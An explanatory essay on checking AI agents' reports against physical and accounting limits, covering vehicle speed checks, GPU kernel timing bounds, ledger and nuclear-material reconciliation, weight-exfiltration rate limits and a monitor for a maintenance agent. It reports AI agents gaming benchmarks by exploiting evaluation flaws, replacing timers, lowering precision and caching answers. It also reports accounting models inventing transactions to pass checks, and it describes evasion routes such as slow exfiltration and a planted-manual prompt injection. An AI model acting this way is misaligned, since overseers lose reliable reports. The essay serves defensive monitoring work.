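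The equipment's physical limits determine the minimum time a process can take. The tank in the earlier example has a floor area of 1.5 square metres. If its inlet pipe can carry at most 2.5 cubic metres an hour, the level cannot rise by more than 28 centimetres in ten minutes. A report of a 50-centimetre rise in that time is false, and the monitor can detect this without a flow meter. Where meters exist, a mass balance is a stricter check because it predicts the actual rise instead of the largest possible one. Engineers can set similar limits on how fast other quantities can change. For example, a machine's estimated remaining life should fall by at most one cycle for each cycle the machine runs.

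### The basic speed check

For something that moves, the monitor divides the distance between two reported positions by the time between them:

implied speed = distance ÷ elapsed time

Suppose a delivery van's top speed is 25 metres a second, or 90 kilometres an hour. It reports its position, then a minute later reports another position 2,000 metres away. The implied speed is 33 metres a second, so at least one report is wrong.

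The monitor has to allow for honest errors first. If each position may be off by *e* and each timestamp by *c*, it should raise an alarm only when

(distance − 2*e*) ÷ (elapsed time + 2*c*) > maximum speed

Even allowing for errors of 10 metres and one second, the van must have averaged at least 32 metres a second, so the alarm is still justified. Errors matter more over short intervals. If two positions recorded one second apart are 40 metres from each other, the implied speed is 40 metres a second, but the position errors alone could account for half of that distance. A longer interval reduces the effect of the errors, as it did for the tank.

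A dishonest agent can still pass the check while reporting false positions. A parked van can report a smooth journey at 25 metres a second and, after an hour, claim to be 90 kilometres from where it is. A single limit for every vehicle, high enough for a sports car, would also let a lorry claim journeys that no lorry could make. A stricter test compares the speed implied by the reported positions with the speed the vehicle reports. Researchers have developed this test furthest for messages between vehicles.

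### Messages between vehicles

In cooperative traffic systems, vehicles regularly broadcast their position, speed and heading by radio so that others nearby can avoid them. Digital signatures show which vehicle sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but they don't show that the contents are true. Similarly, an AI agent with valid credentials can file false reports.

*Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2016) distinguishes two ways to test the contents of a vehicle's message. A plausibility check compares the message with a model, such as the laws of physics. For example, it can compare the distance a vehicle covered between two messages with the speed stated in them. A consistency check compares messages with one another, usually across several vehicles, for instance by testing a new message against the average speed on a motorway.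 Plausibility checks have the advantage of still working when most nearby vehicles are dishonest.

The European standards body ETSI has written such checks into a reporting system. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026) sorts them into five classes by what a message contradicts:

| Class | What the message contradicts | Example |
|---|---|---|
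| 1 | Plausible limits on its own values | A speed too high for the type of vehicle |
| 2 | Earlier messages of the same type from the same vehicle | A change of position that doesn't fit the stated speed |
| 3 | What the receiver knows about its surroundings | A position off the road or inside a building |
| 4 | The receiver's own sensors | A position that doesn't fit the radar |
| 5 | Other vehicles' messages, or other types of message from the same vehicle | Two vehicles in the same place |

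Messages that follow each other too quickly fall into class 2. Filatov added a machine-readable list of reportable observations to ETSI's code repository. One of these observations is a message time outside the validity period of the sender's certificate. ETSI's *TS 103 918* (2023) sets out separate tests for detectors of false speeds, positions and accelerations.

A vehicle that detects a contradiction can report it to a central authority, which may revoke the sender's certificate. The report has to contain the original signed messages so that the authority can verify the problem. A class 2 report needs only two signed messages that contradict each other, so the authority does not have to trust the vehicle that reported them. A class 4 report may depend on the reporting vehicle's radar, which could be faulty or falsified. An operator could get the same benefit by requiring an AI agent to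 sign its reports, because the agent could not later deny having made two incompatible ones.

### Detection results on VeReMi

*VeReMi* (van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, 2018) provides data from simulated traffic in Luxembourg for comparing checks of this kind. The data come from 225 simulations of 100 seconds each, with 35 to 519 vehicles that broadcast once a second. Depending on the simulation, an average of 10, 20 or 30% of the vehicles sent false positions, in one of five ways.

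They tested four simple checks. A range check rejects a position too far away for the receiver to have picked up the signal. A speed check compares the stated speed with the speed implied by the last two positions. A distance-moved check flags a vehicle that has hardly moved. The fourth check, which flags unknown vehicles that suddenly appear close by, never did better than the others. The results for the first three were:

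| False position | Range check | Speed check | Distance-moved check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed point | Good | Poor | Good |
| True position plus a fixed offset | Varies with where the vehicles are | Little better than chance | No better than chance |
| Random point in the area | Good | Good | Detects none |
| True position plus a random offset | Weaker | Good | Detects none |
| Normal at first, then frozen | Weaker | Good at strict thresholds | Good in dense traffic |

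The speed check cannot detect the fixed offset because the offset moves every position by the same amount, about 290 metres in these tests. The distance between two false positions equals the distance between the true ones, so the implied speed is correct. No comparison among the vehicle's own reported positions and speeds can reveal the offset, so the receiver needs outside evidence, such as its radar, a map or the range of the radio signal.

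Honest drivers also set off the speed check. Suppose a car travelling at 14 metres a second brakes hard, at 6 metres a second squared. Over the next second it averages 11 metres a second, but at the end of that second it reports a speed of 8. The gap of 3 metres a second exceeds the strictest threshold in the tests, 2.5. More frequent messages would shrink the gap but make position errors matter more, since an error of one metre over a tenth of a second changes the calculated speed by 10 metres a second. Van der Heijden and colleagues suggest combining checks, because the range and speed checks catch different attacks.

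These results probably overstate how well the checks work. In the runs reported in detail, 30% of vehicles sent false data, so even random alarms would have been right 30% of the time. If only one vehicle in a thousand sent false data, the same error rates would make nearly every alarm false. The simulated attackers also did not adapt to the checks, and all attackers in a run used the same attack. *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024) describes a version of the data that covers 19 types of attack, but 30% of the vehicles in it still misbehave.

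### Limits set by computing hardware

Computers also have speed limits. Most AI models run on GPUs, which are processors that do many calculations at once. Programmers make the models faster by rewriting kernels, the small programs that each carry out an operation on the GPU. AI agents now do some of this rewriting and report how fast their kernels run.

Suppose a kernel has to read 400 megabytes from a memory that delivers 4 terabytes a second. The reading alone takes 0.1 milliseconds, so a claim of 0.05 milliseconds is false whatever the kernel does with the data. Arithmetic sets a second limit, and the kernel can't be faster than the slower of the two:

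shortest time = the larger of (operations ÷ operations per second) and (bytes ÷ bytes per second)

Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a widely used set of kernel-writing tasks, calculates the minimum time needed to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on an Nvidia H100 GPU. The usual method needs about 137 billion operations, which take at least 0.138 milliseconds. Reading both matrices and writing the result takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. *KernelBench v0.1* therefore treats any time below 0.138 milliseconds, the larger of these two minimums, as a sign that something is wrong.

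That is a sensible trigger for a review, but only the memory limit comes close to showing that a time is impossible. The 137 billion operations are the count for one method, and a better algorithm might need fewer. Any algorithm would still have to read all the inputs if the answer depends on all of them.

The memory limit holds only if the data come from main memory and the kernel has to read every byte. If a kernel runs repeatedly, some of the data may still be in the faster on-chip cache from the previous run. The kernel may not need to read every byte if the data contain repeated values or zeros in known places.

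### Sakana AI's speedups

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI released a system in which language models write GPU kernels and repeatedly improve them. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in tests on 250 KernelBench tasks, 186 of the kernels at least matched PyTorch, the standard machine-learning library, with a median speedup of 1.52 times among those 186. On the project's web page, Lange and colleagues claimed speedups of up to 381 times for one operation and 147 times for another. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the company as saying that speedups reached 10 to 100 times.

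A Twitter user who tested the kernels found that some had never passed a proper test. The system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let those kernels avoid the correctness check. Sakana AI acknowledged this within days. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's statement that this happened in "a number of cases", while in its own report the company now describes it as "a small percentage". The company also made its evaluation code more robust.

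Seven months later, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported results for a revised system on 200 of the tasks. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times without the flawed tasks. The paper lists more than 80 flawed tasks, and two of them show how a hardware limit can be misleading.

In one case, the kernel had to multiply a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except along one diagonal. PyTorch's version treated the diagonal matrix as a full one. For matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, that takes 137 billion operations, nearly all of them on zeros. The agent's kernel instead multiplied each row by its diagonal number, which takes only 17 million operations, and ran 51 times as fast. Its speed was real, even though it could have broken a limit based on the original's arithmetic.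 The memory limit changes much less, because the shorter method still has to read one full matrix and write another, which is about two thirds of the original traffic.

In the other task, one step produced the number 1 whatever the inputs. A kernel that wrote the 1 directly ran 124 times as fast as PyTorch. When a task's answer doesn't depend on its inputs, a program doesn't have to read them, so even the memory limit no longer applies.

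The monitor needs a kernel's running time, not just its speedup, to tell whether a claim is possible. If the original takes 0.5 milliseconds and the limit is 0.1 milliseconds, no kernel can be more than five times as fast, but an inefficient original might leave room for a factor of 100.

### Screening AI-written code in 2026

*SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around such limits at the chipmaker Nvidia. Its 235 tasks come from 124 AI models. A program calculates the hardware limit for each task, and a kernel's score depends on how much of the gap between a baseline time and that limit it closes. If a kernel appears to run faster than the limit, the designers review both the kernel and the limit. A legitimate kernel might beat the limit by exploiting repeated values in the data, because the program accounts only for the data's size. The designers also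 clear the chip's cache before each timed run to keep the memory limit valid.

When they set AI agents to work on the tasks, they rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%. The most common reasons were:

| What the submission did | Submissions | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated at lower precision than the task required | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replaced functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Did work where the timer did not record it | 100 | 2.5% |
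| Reused an earlier answer | 67 | 1.6% |

No outside attacker was involved. The agents' task was to produce fast code, and some of what they produced interfered with the measurement instead.

The rejections came from tests during the run and a language model's review of the code, not from the hardware limit. A limit would probably miss much of this behaviour, because a kernel that calculates at lower precision does less work than it should but may still take longer than the minimum time the limit sets. The agents' kernels typically closed less than two thirds of the gap between PyTorch's time and the limit. If the limit is 0.1 milliseconds and the fastest legitimate kernel takes 0.2, an illegitimate one with a reported time of 0.12 would pass and appear to set a record. For this reason, Stanford Scaling Intelligence recommends a closer look at any kernel that comes very near its limit.

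The limit is even looser for very short tasks, because starting a kernel can take longer than the work it does. Stanford Scaling Intelligence therefore enlarged many of its tasks. One simple operation now takes 6.97 milliseconds instead of 0.013, so the start-up time is negligible.

Other work from 2026 reports similar behaviour or guards against it. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, agents reported speedups of more than 1,000 times for kernels that calculated an answer once and then returned the stored copy. The researchers then added rules against this to every agent's instructions, which helps only if the agents follow them. *CANN Bench*, for Huawei's Ascend chips, gives credit for speed only if the evaluator can observe the submitted kernel running on the chip. *KernelBench-Verified* corrects the baseline and adds hidden tests. Two language models then review the 453 kernels that still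 appear faster, looking for code that gains speed or saves memory by giving wrong results.

### Clocks that the agent cannot set

Replacing the timing functions is the simplest way to defeat a speed check. The monitor divides distance by time, so if the agent supplies the time, it can make any journey look possible. For example, an agent could get a report of a lorry covering 300 kilometres in ten minutes past the check by dating the lorry's first report four hours earlier.

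The monitor can avoid part of this problem by recording when each report arrives. The VeReMi logs include both the sender's claimed time and the receiver's own. Radio signals travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so the two times should differ only by clock errors and processing delays when the vehicles are close together.

The arrival time proves that the agent wrote the report before then, but not how long before. To limit how old the report could be, the monitor can use a standard security technique and send the agent a fresh random number to include in its reply. The agent can write a reply containing that number only after the monitor has sent it. Neither step shows when the agent measured the position, since it could put an old position in a new message. Establishing the time of measurement requires a sensor with its own clock and its own path to the monitor.

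Lin and colleagues protect their timer by checking before and after each run that nothing has replaced the critical timing functions. A clock on a separate computer would provide another test. If a kernel's timer shows 0.1 milliseconds a run, 10,000 runs should take about one second. If the outside clock shows two seconds, the timer is wrong or isn't measuring some of the work. The outside clock can't reveal a kernel that skips the work and returns a stored answer, because that kernel really is fast. The hardware limit can catch it if the stored answer comes back sooner than the real calculation could have finished.

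## Checks based on accounts that must balance

An agent that pays suppliers or ships goods may never touch equipment that a monitor could model, but it does leave accounts that must balance. What a firm held at the start of a month, plus what came in, minus what went out, must equal what it holds at the end. The mass balance of a tank applies the same rule to water.

### Double-entry bookkeeping

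In double-entry bookkeeping, the bookkeeper enters every transaction in at least two accounts, as a debit in one and an equal credit in another. If a firm pays $500 in cash for a pump, the bookkeeper debits the equipment account $500 and credits the cash account $500. Total debits therefore always equal total credits, and the firm's assets always equal what it owes plus what belongs to its owners. A balance sheet shows both sides of the second equation.

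These invariants are good at catching accidental errors. If a bookkeeper enters $540 on one side and $450 on the other, the totals differ by $90 and somebody has to find out why.

Balance checks are much weaker against false entries. Debits equal credits only because bookkeepers enter them that way, whereas water conserves its mass whether or not anyone measures it. Accounting software also commonly rejects an entry that doesn't balance. An agent could record a $3,000 sale that never happened by adding $3,000 to what customers owe and $3,000 to revenue, and the books would still balance. They would also balance if the agent left out a real sale, charged a cost to the wrong account or got an amount wrong on both sides. The simulated vehicles that shifted all their reported positions by the same distance escaped the speed check for a similar reason.

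### Records that someone else keeps

Accountants therefore compare the books with other records. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI models on accounting work, defines reconciliation as tying two sources together, finding the differences, and explaining or correcting them.

Suppose a firm's ledger shows $18,400 in its bank account and the bank's statement shows $18,500. The ledger already includes a $900 payment that the bank has not yet processed, so the bank's figure will soon fall to $17,600, and $800 is missing. This comparison is stronger than checking that the ledger balances internally, because the agent that keeps the ledger can't change the bank's figure. To falsify both records, the agent would have to break into the bank or find an accomplice there.

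The agent can still make the totals agree by changing the ledger. If it records $800 of bank charges that the bank never made, the ledger falls to $17,600 and matches the statement. Accountants use the term "plug entry" for an entry invented to close a gap. A monitor that compares only totals would miss the plug entry, but one that matches each ledger entry to a line on the statement would find no line for the $800. As with a sensor's readings, the monitor has to get the statement directly from its source, the bank.

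Two records in separate files may not be independent, because one mistake can affect both. In one of the *APEX-Accounting* tasks, the model Muse Spark 1.1 had to reconcile a law firm's list of costs advanced for clients with the matching account in its general ledger. Both showed zero, so the model concluded that they reconciled. But the firm had wrongly recorded $23,500 of outside lawyers' fees as its own expense instead of as an advance, which kept the money out of both records. Benchek and colleagues found that the model had retrieved the bills but never opened the document that authorised the firm to recover the cost.

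The bank's statement would not have helped here, since it would show the same payment to the same lawyers either way. A bank can confirm that money moved, but confirming why usually takes a contract, an invoice or the other party.

### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear plants keep the strictest accounts of this kind, because a small amount of missing material could make a bomb. A plant that reprocesses spent fuel handles plutonium as a liquid or a powder, which nobody can count item by item. Its operators measure the stock at intervals and calculate the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

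MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant opens the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000, ships 7,900 and finds 560 at the end, its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 40 kilograms. Measurement error in these four quantities may be enough to explain the gap, whereas in ordinary bookkeeping a gap like that would mean a mistake or a theft.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's goal is to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which for separated plutonium is 8 kilograms, within one month. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the formula that the agency once used for the smallest loss a plant's accounts could be expected to reveal:

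detectable loss = 3.29 × relative uncertainty × throughput

The 3.29 is the sum of two margins. Suppose the balance for 8,000 kilograms a year has a standard deviation of 1%, or 80 kilograms. To keep false alarms to 5%, the alarm threshold must be 1.645 standard deviations above zero, or 132 kilograms. A true loss of 132 kilograms would trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement errors are as likely to lower the MUF as to raise it. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the loss must exceed the threshold by another 1.645 standard deviations, for a total of 263 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities.

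A loss of 8 kilograms barely changes anything. It raises the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%.

The example is close to a real plant, the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated its detectable loss at 246 kilograms, assuming one inventory a year. Lyman, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, writes that the agency's expected uncertainty for such plants was still 1% in 2001. He also argues that the 5% limit on false alarms dates from the 1970s and is too cautious for material this dangerous. Relaxing the limit would help less than improving the measurements, which are the main obstacle. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, the detectable loss in the example would still be 199 kilograms.

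### More frequent balances and running totals

If measurement error grows with throughput, an obvious remedy is to balance the accounts more often, so that less material passes through between inventories. With the same 1% uncertainty, the example plant would have these limits:

| Interval | Throughput | Standard deviation | Detectable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg |
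| Month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg |
| Week | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg |

Miller likewise found that weekly inventories could reveal the sudden loss of 8 kilograms at a large plant. But a full inventory of such a plant takes about a week, because workers have to clean out the equipment, measure what they find and resolve discrepancies. The alternative is near-real-time accountancy, which estimates the material inside the equipment while the plant runs.

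That adds an error that the table leaves out. Suppose the pipes and tanks hold 500 kilograms, which instruments can measure to within 1%. Each weekly balance then has an error of 5 kilograms in its opening stock and another in its closing stock, which raises the smallest detectable loss from 5 kilograms to 24. Weekly tests also produce more false alarms, about two or three a year if each test has a 5% chance of one.

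A thief could take 8 kilograms over a year at 150 grams a week, a tenth of the weekly standard deviation. Sequential tests address this by adding up the results of successive balances, as the cumulative-sum test does with residuals. Annibal (1990) covers such tests in a thesis on accounting at a plant for fast-reactor fuel, along with the effect of negative correlation between results. The correlation arises because one week's closing stock is the next week's opening stock. If the instruments read 5 kilograms low on Sunday night, 5 kilograms appear to go missing in the week just ended and to return in the next. The error cancels out in the running total, but a test that treats the weeks as independent will miscalculate how unlikely a run of results is.

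How much a running total helps depends on whether the remaining errors cancel. If the weekly 1% errors on receipts and shipments were random and independent, most would cancel over a year, leaving a standard deviation of 11 kilograms and a detectable loss of about 36 kilograms, before counting the errors in the first and last stock measurements. If they came from one badly calibrated instrument, they would all be in the same direction and add up to the original 80 kilograms. A steady loss and a steady calibration error look alike in the accounts, so the plant would need a different instrument to tell them apart.

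Seals and cameras reduce how much inspectors have to measure. If inspectors measure a container and then seal it, they can reuse that measurement while the seal is intact, without adding a new error. A camera can show whether anyone moved the container. These measures suit finished material in storage better than liquid moving through pipes, and they add the seals and recordings to the trusted base. Lyman notes that the agency reported using this approach for plutonium scrap at one Japanese site, but he could find no public account of the results.

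### What plants found in practice

At a Japanese fuel factory in Tokaimura, the material unaccounted for (MUF) had grown to about 69 kilograms of plutonium by 1994. The operator attributed this to powder stuck inside the equipment. It had built an instrument to measure the powder in place, but the measurements had an uncertainty of about 15%, or 10 kilograms, so inspectors couldn't rule out from these measurements alone that 8 kilograms was missing. The operator at first refused to cut the equipment open, but changed its mind after an outside group publicised the dispute. It then spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing equipment, and announced in November 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kilograms.

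Japan's reprocessing plant at Tokai had a larger discrepancy. By 2003 it had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium than the estimated amount in the fuel it had received since 1977. Japan later attributed 106 kilograms to liquid waste, 12 to discarded fuel casings and 29 to radioactive decay, which turns some plutonium into americium. That left 59 kilograms unexplained. A balance has to account for every legitimate loss, including decay. Lyman doubts that the figures other than decay could be known so precisely, because plutonium in waste is hard to measure.

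In February 2005, Britain's Sellafield site reported a plutonium shortfall of 29.6 kilograms. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Plant Can't Account for 66 Pounds of Plutonium*, the authorities regarded it as an accounting matter, within international standards, and saw no evidence of a real loss. They may well have been right, but figures with errors this large can't confirm that, because they would also be compatible with a theft of 8 kilograms.

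A few months later Sellafield disclosed a real loss. A broken pipe in its Thorp plant had leaked 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium. Several safety indicators were malfunctioning, and the first sign of trouble came from the accounts. In March 2005, eight months after the leak began, the plant's safeguards staff noticed an unusual difference between the amount of material the senders had declared and the amount the plant had measured. Comparing the plant's measurements with the senders' records worked when the safety alarms had not, but it was very slow. The operator had told a conference in 2001 that near-real-time accountancy was fully operational at Thorp, but said after the leak that its accounts were not designed to track material in anything close to real time.

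No thief is known to have altered the figures at any of these plants, but Lyman's broader worry is about an operator who would alter them. The designers of the Rokkasho safeguards called full cooperation between the agency, the state and the operator the most important factor in the safeguards' success. Inspectors there had to share a laboratory with the operator, which could give the operator a chance to tamper with samples.

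### Counting the data that leaves

AI companies can keep a similar account of data. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The weights of a frontier model take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. Sending a file that size out over a low-bandwidth connection takes time.

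In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* announced "preliminary" limits on the rate at which data could leave the secure systems that hold its weights. Security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests someone is copying the weights. The company expected eventually to set the limits so low that an attacker would find it very difficult to take the weights unnoticed, even after breaking into much of the rest of its systems. Its fuller report describes the control as experimental, and as a step towards possibly moving the weights to networks with no outside connection. To set the limits, Anthropic says, it had to learn what data was leaving, which improved its ability to detect other intrusions.

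The arithmetic is simple:

time to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ rate of unnoticed outflow

At 10 megabytes a second, one terabyte takes about 28 hours to send. But a company serving customers also sends out a lot of legitimate data. An estimate in the discussion of *Text compression can help secure model weights* puts OpenAI's text output at about one terabyte a day, roughly the size of one frontier model. Sending out a copy of the model within a day would therefore double the outflow, which any sensible monitor would detect. Spread over 100 days, the copy would add only 1% to the traffic, and over a year about 0.3%, which is not much more than the 0.1% that a significant quantity of plutonium represents at the example plant.

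Computers can count bytes exactly, so the uncertainty here comes from not knowing how many bytes should have left. The monitor could reduce it by reconciling the outflow with a separate record of the answers that customers received. A stricter method is to inspect the content. MIRI distinguishes between limiting the amount and rate of traffic and using network taps, which typically record the traffic itself. A tap could log a model's input and output text, and a second set of computers could then repeat the work to confirm that each output is what it should be.

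These limits protect only things that are large, since a password or a short description of a training method would fit into a single message. Anthropic's 2025 standard also excluded sophisticated insiders and any state that targets the company specifically, and it listed only people and organisations as attackers. Its risk report of February 2026 assesses the danger of a model copying itself out, which Anthropic calls "self-exfiltration". The equipment that enforces the limit has to be part of the trusted base to protect against that danger.

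### AI agents that have to close the books

In July 2025 the AI vendor Penrose released AccountingBench, which tests whether language models can close the books of a real software company, meaning complete the entries for a period and check the balances. The models worked through a year of data from the company's payment, expense, payroll and banking services. One of the developers wrote on Hacker News that Claude 4 and Grok 4 came within 1% of human accountants in the first month. Errors then accumulated in every model's accounts, and the later months were far off. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* presents this as a failed test.

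The models nevertheless kept passing the reconciliation checks. Penrose, quoted in another forum thread on frontpage, explained that a model could satisfy a check by inventing transactions or pulling in unrelated ones until the numbers added up, even though its instructions explicitly forbade this. Anyone watching only the checks would have seen steady progress while the accounts got worse. People in the thread pointed out that human bookkeepers take the same shortcut, and one of them described invented entries as really common. The test covered one company, and Penrose's explanation does not include how often each model did this.

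Newer tests show more clearly how well models do the accounting itself. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave six models bundles of invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents from invented businesses. The models had to write the journal entries, cite the documents supporting each one and produce a balance sheet. The best, GPT-5, got the balance sheet exactly right for 46% of the ordinary bundles. GPT-5 ran at a low reasoning setting and several of the other models were small, so stronger models would probably do better.

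Some models were better at writing entries than at reporting balance sheets. When Tumpati and colleagues had a program add up DeepSeek Chat's entries, the result was correct for 47% of the bundles, but the balance sheet the model reported was correct for only 7%. A monitor should therefore calculate the totals from the entries rather than rely on the agent's summary.

Another 230 bundles contained a planted contradiction, such as a bank statement whose closing balance conflicted with another document. The correct response was to flag the contradiction and produce no balance sheet. The six models detected a problem in 80% of all attempts and also identified the type of contradiction in 72%.

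On a smaller set of bundles, Tumpati and colleagues then used a program to compare the balance sheet a model had submitted with the one its entries implied. If they disagreed, the program showed the model the size of each gap, but not the correct figures, and the model had one chance to revise its answer. The share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points in the three models tested. But the share of planted contradictions that the models correctly identified fell by 13 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 17 for Qwen 3 235B and 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers think that seeing the gaps led the models to focus on making the numbers match rather than checking whether the documents conflicted.

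That set had only 23 contradictory bundles, so the drops amount to about three, four and twelve bundles. The first drop is not statistically significant, but the drop of twelve is hard to dismiss. A message meant to help the model fix its arithmetic made it less likely to report that the evidence itself was bad.

*APEX-Accounting* tested more recent models in July 2026 on 160 harder tasks, which accountants wrote and set in ten invented companies. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the marking criteria overall and 59.4% on reconciliation. Each model tried every task eight times. No model got more than 21.5% of the tasks entirely right at least once, or more than 2.6% entirely right all eight times. The designers had chosen tasks on which three earlier models scored poorly, so these figures understate performance on routine work.

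Most of the failures that Benchek and colleagues examined came from faulty reasoning, often about documents the model had already found. Claude Fable 5, for example, treated a programme director's report as the donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. Such an entry still balances, so the error can be found only by comparing the entry with the donor's terms.

Models do better on narrower jobs. Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* reports that leading models outperformed outsourced accountants at classifying 2,000 transactions from four businesses. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.2% on 101 accounting questions, ahead of the newer Opus 4.8 at 75.3% and Opus 5 at 72.3%, according to DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026). Both companies sell accounting software. If their results hold up, a firm could reasonably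 let a model sort its transactions but should not assume that the next version will be more accurate.

### When the agent earns a reward for balancing

Penrose's developer remarked that accounts are verifiable, so companies could in principle train models to keep them correctly by reinforcement learning, in which a model earns a reward when its output passes a test. If the test checks only that the books balance, an agent with an $800 discrepancy earns the same reward for inventing a charge as for searching a month of bank transactions to find the real cause. Inventing a charge takes less work, so training could well make it more common.

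Neither AccountingBench nor *FinBalance* measured this. AccountingBench required the models to pass the checks but did not train them on the result, and *FinBalance* only showed the models a discrepancy. In both, the models still favoured making the figures agree over getting them right, which is a poor starting point for training that rewards agreement.

One precaution is to let the agent leave a gap open. If "$800 unexplained" is an acceptable answer, the agent has less reason to invent a charge, and a person learns that there is something to investigate. Another is to accept an entry only when it matches a document from outside the firm, though with present models this would create a lot of work for reviewers. In *FinBalance*, Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries where it had the right account and amount, and stronger instructions to cite carefully made almost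 no difference.

Nuclear accountants already report the gap, the MUF, as a separate figure and expect it to differ from zero. At the example plant, honest measurements would put the yearly MUF within one kilogram of zero only about once in a hundred years. Several such results in a row would be reason to ask whether someone had adjusted the figures. In an ordinary ledger, an exact balance is not suspicious, because honest books also balance to the cent. A monitor can instead check how the agent reached the balance by counting the entries with no outside document to support them and totalling their value.

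## Physical monitors around language-model agents

Machines wear out as they run, which limits how an honest estimate of a machine's remaining life can change. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) uses that limit to monitor a language-model agent that schedules maintenance.

The agent depends on a separate model that uses the last 30 cycles of an engine's sensor data to predict how many cycles remain before the engine fails. A cycle is one use of the engine, such as a flight. The agent receives the prediction, looks up a procedure in a collection of manuals and issues a work order.

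An adversary can plant a false instruction in a manual, which may lead the agent to order the wrong work even though the prediction is correct. An adversary can also make small changes to the sensor readings that make the prediction wrong, so that an agent working properly still makes a bad decision. Either way, the operator might service a healthy engine unnecessarily or keep using one that is about to fail. ConfGuard has a separate check for each type of attack.

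### Remaining life as an invariant

The prediction model treats any remaining life above 125 cycles as 125. On this capped scale, the true value stays at 125 while the engine is new, then falls by one with every cycle, and it rises only if someone repairs the engine.

Predictions are noisier than the true value, so the monitor compares each new one with a longer history. It takes up to 30 predictions it has already accepted for the same engine and subtracts from each the number of cycles since it was made. The median of the results is the expected value. For the upper limit only, the monitor skips this subtraction for predictions near the cap of 125, because a healthy engine can stay at the cap for a long time. If a new prediction is too far from the expected value, the monitor refers the case to a person and the agent never receives the prediction.

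Suppose the monitor accepted predictions of 84, 80 and 81 cycles, made three, two and one cycles ago. Subtracting the cycles that have passed since each prediction gives 81, 78 and 80, with a median of 80. With a tolerance of 20 cycles, close to the one used in the tests, the monitor accepts a new prediction between 60 and 100. If falsified readings push the prediction down to 15, the monitor raises an alarm. The rejected prediction does not enter the history, so it cannot distort later comparisons.

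Arunkumar and colleagues first tried a simpler check, which required only that predictions stay within a fixed physical range. That check cannot detect an attack that makes a failing engine look healthy, because 100 remaining cycles is a possible value for some engines and is implausible only for an engine that had 20 left the day before.

### Setting the false-alarm rate

The operator chooses what share of an engine's windows, or 30-cycle sets of readings, the monitor may flag on average when nobody is attacking. For a 5% target, the usual method of scoring many normal windows and setting the threshold at the score that only 5% of them exceed fails here for two reasons. Neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 cycles, so they are far from independent. The monitor also leaves rejected predictions out of its history, so it compares the next predictions with older ones, and one false alarm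 can start a run of them. With a history of five predictions, a threshold the researchers set this way for 5% flagged 14% of normal windows.

They therefore run the whole monitor over complete engine records. Starting from the usual threshold, they multiply it by the smallest factor, never below 1, that satisfies:

(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₘ + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1) ≤ *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of engines and *ρ* is the chosen rate. Each *s* is the largest share of one engine's windows that the monitor flags at that factor or any larger one. The extra 1 allows for the worst case, in which the monitor flags every window of the next engine. With 50 engines and a 5% target, the shares can add up to at most 1.55, an average of 3.1% per engine. A 1% target is impossible with 50 engines because the extra 1 alone contributes almost 2%. A 1% target needs at least 99 engines, and a 5% target needs at least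 19.

The usual threshold already met the condition with a history of 30 predictions, and the monitor flagged 2.7% of normal windows. At that rate, a fleet of 100 engines, each flying once a day, would produce two or three false alarms daily. The guarantee applies to the average engine in a fleet like the one used for calibration, but not to the worst engine or to a fleet whose working conditions have changed.

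### Comparing decisions

The history check does not detect a false instruction in a manual, because the prediction is still correct. The second check therefore compares the agent's decision with one that a fixed rule derives from the same sensor data.

On earlier engines, 90% of predictions were within 27.9 cycles of the truth, so the monitor puts a margin of 27.9 cycles on either side of each prediction. The rule calls for immediate maintenance if the whole interval lies below 25 cycles, no action if it all lies above 60, and an inspection otherwise.

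In the paper's example, the model predicts a remaining life of 70 cycles, which gives an interval from 42.1 to 97.9. A planted service bulletin contains an instruction to replace the unit immediately. The agent orders immediate maintenance but reports the prediction truthfully. A check on the reported number alone would pass the order, because 70 lies inside the interval, but the decision check rejects it because the interval calls for an inspection. The agent then gets one more attempt with restricted options, and if that fails too, a person decides.

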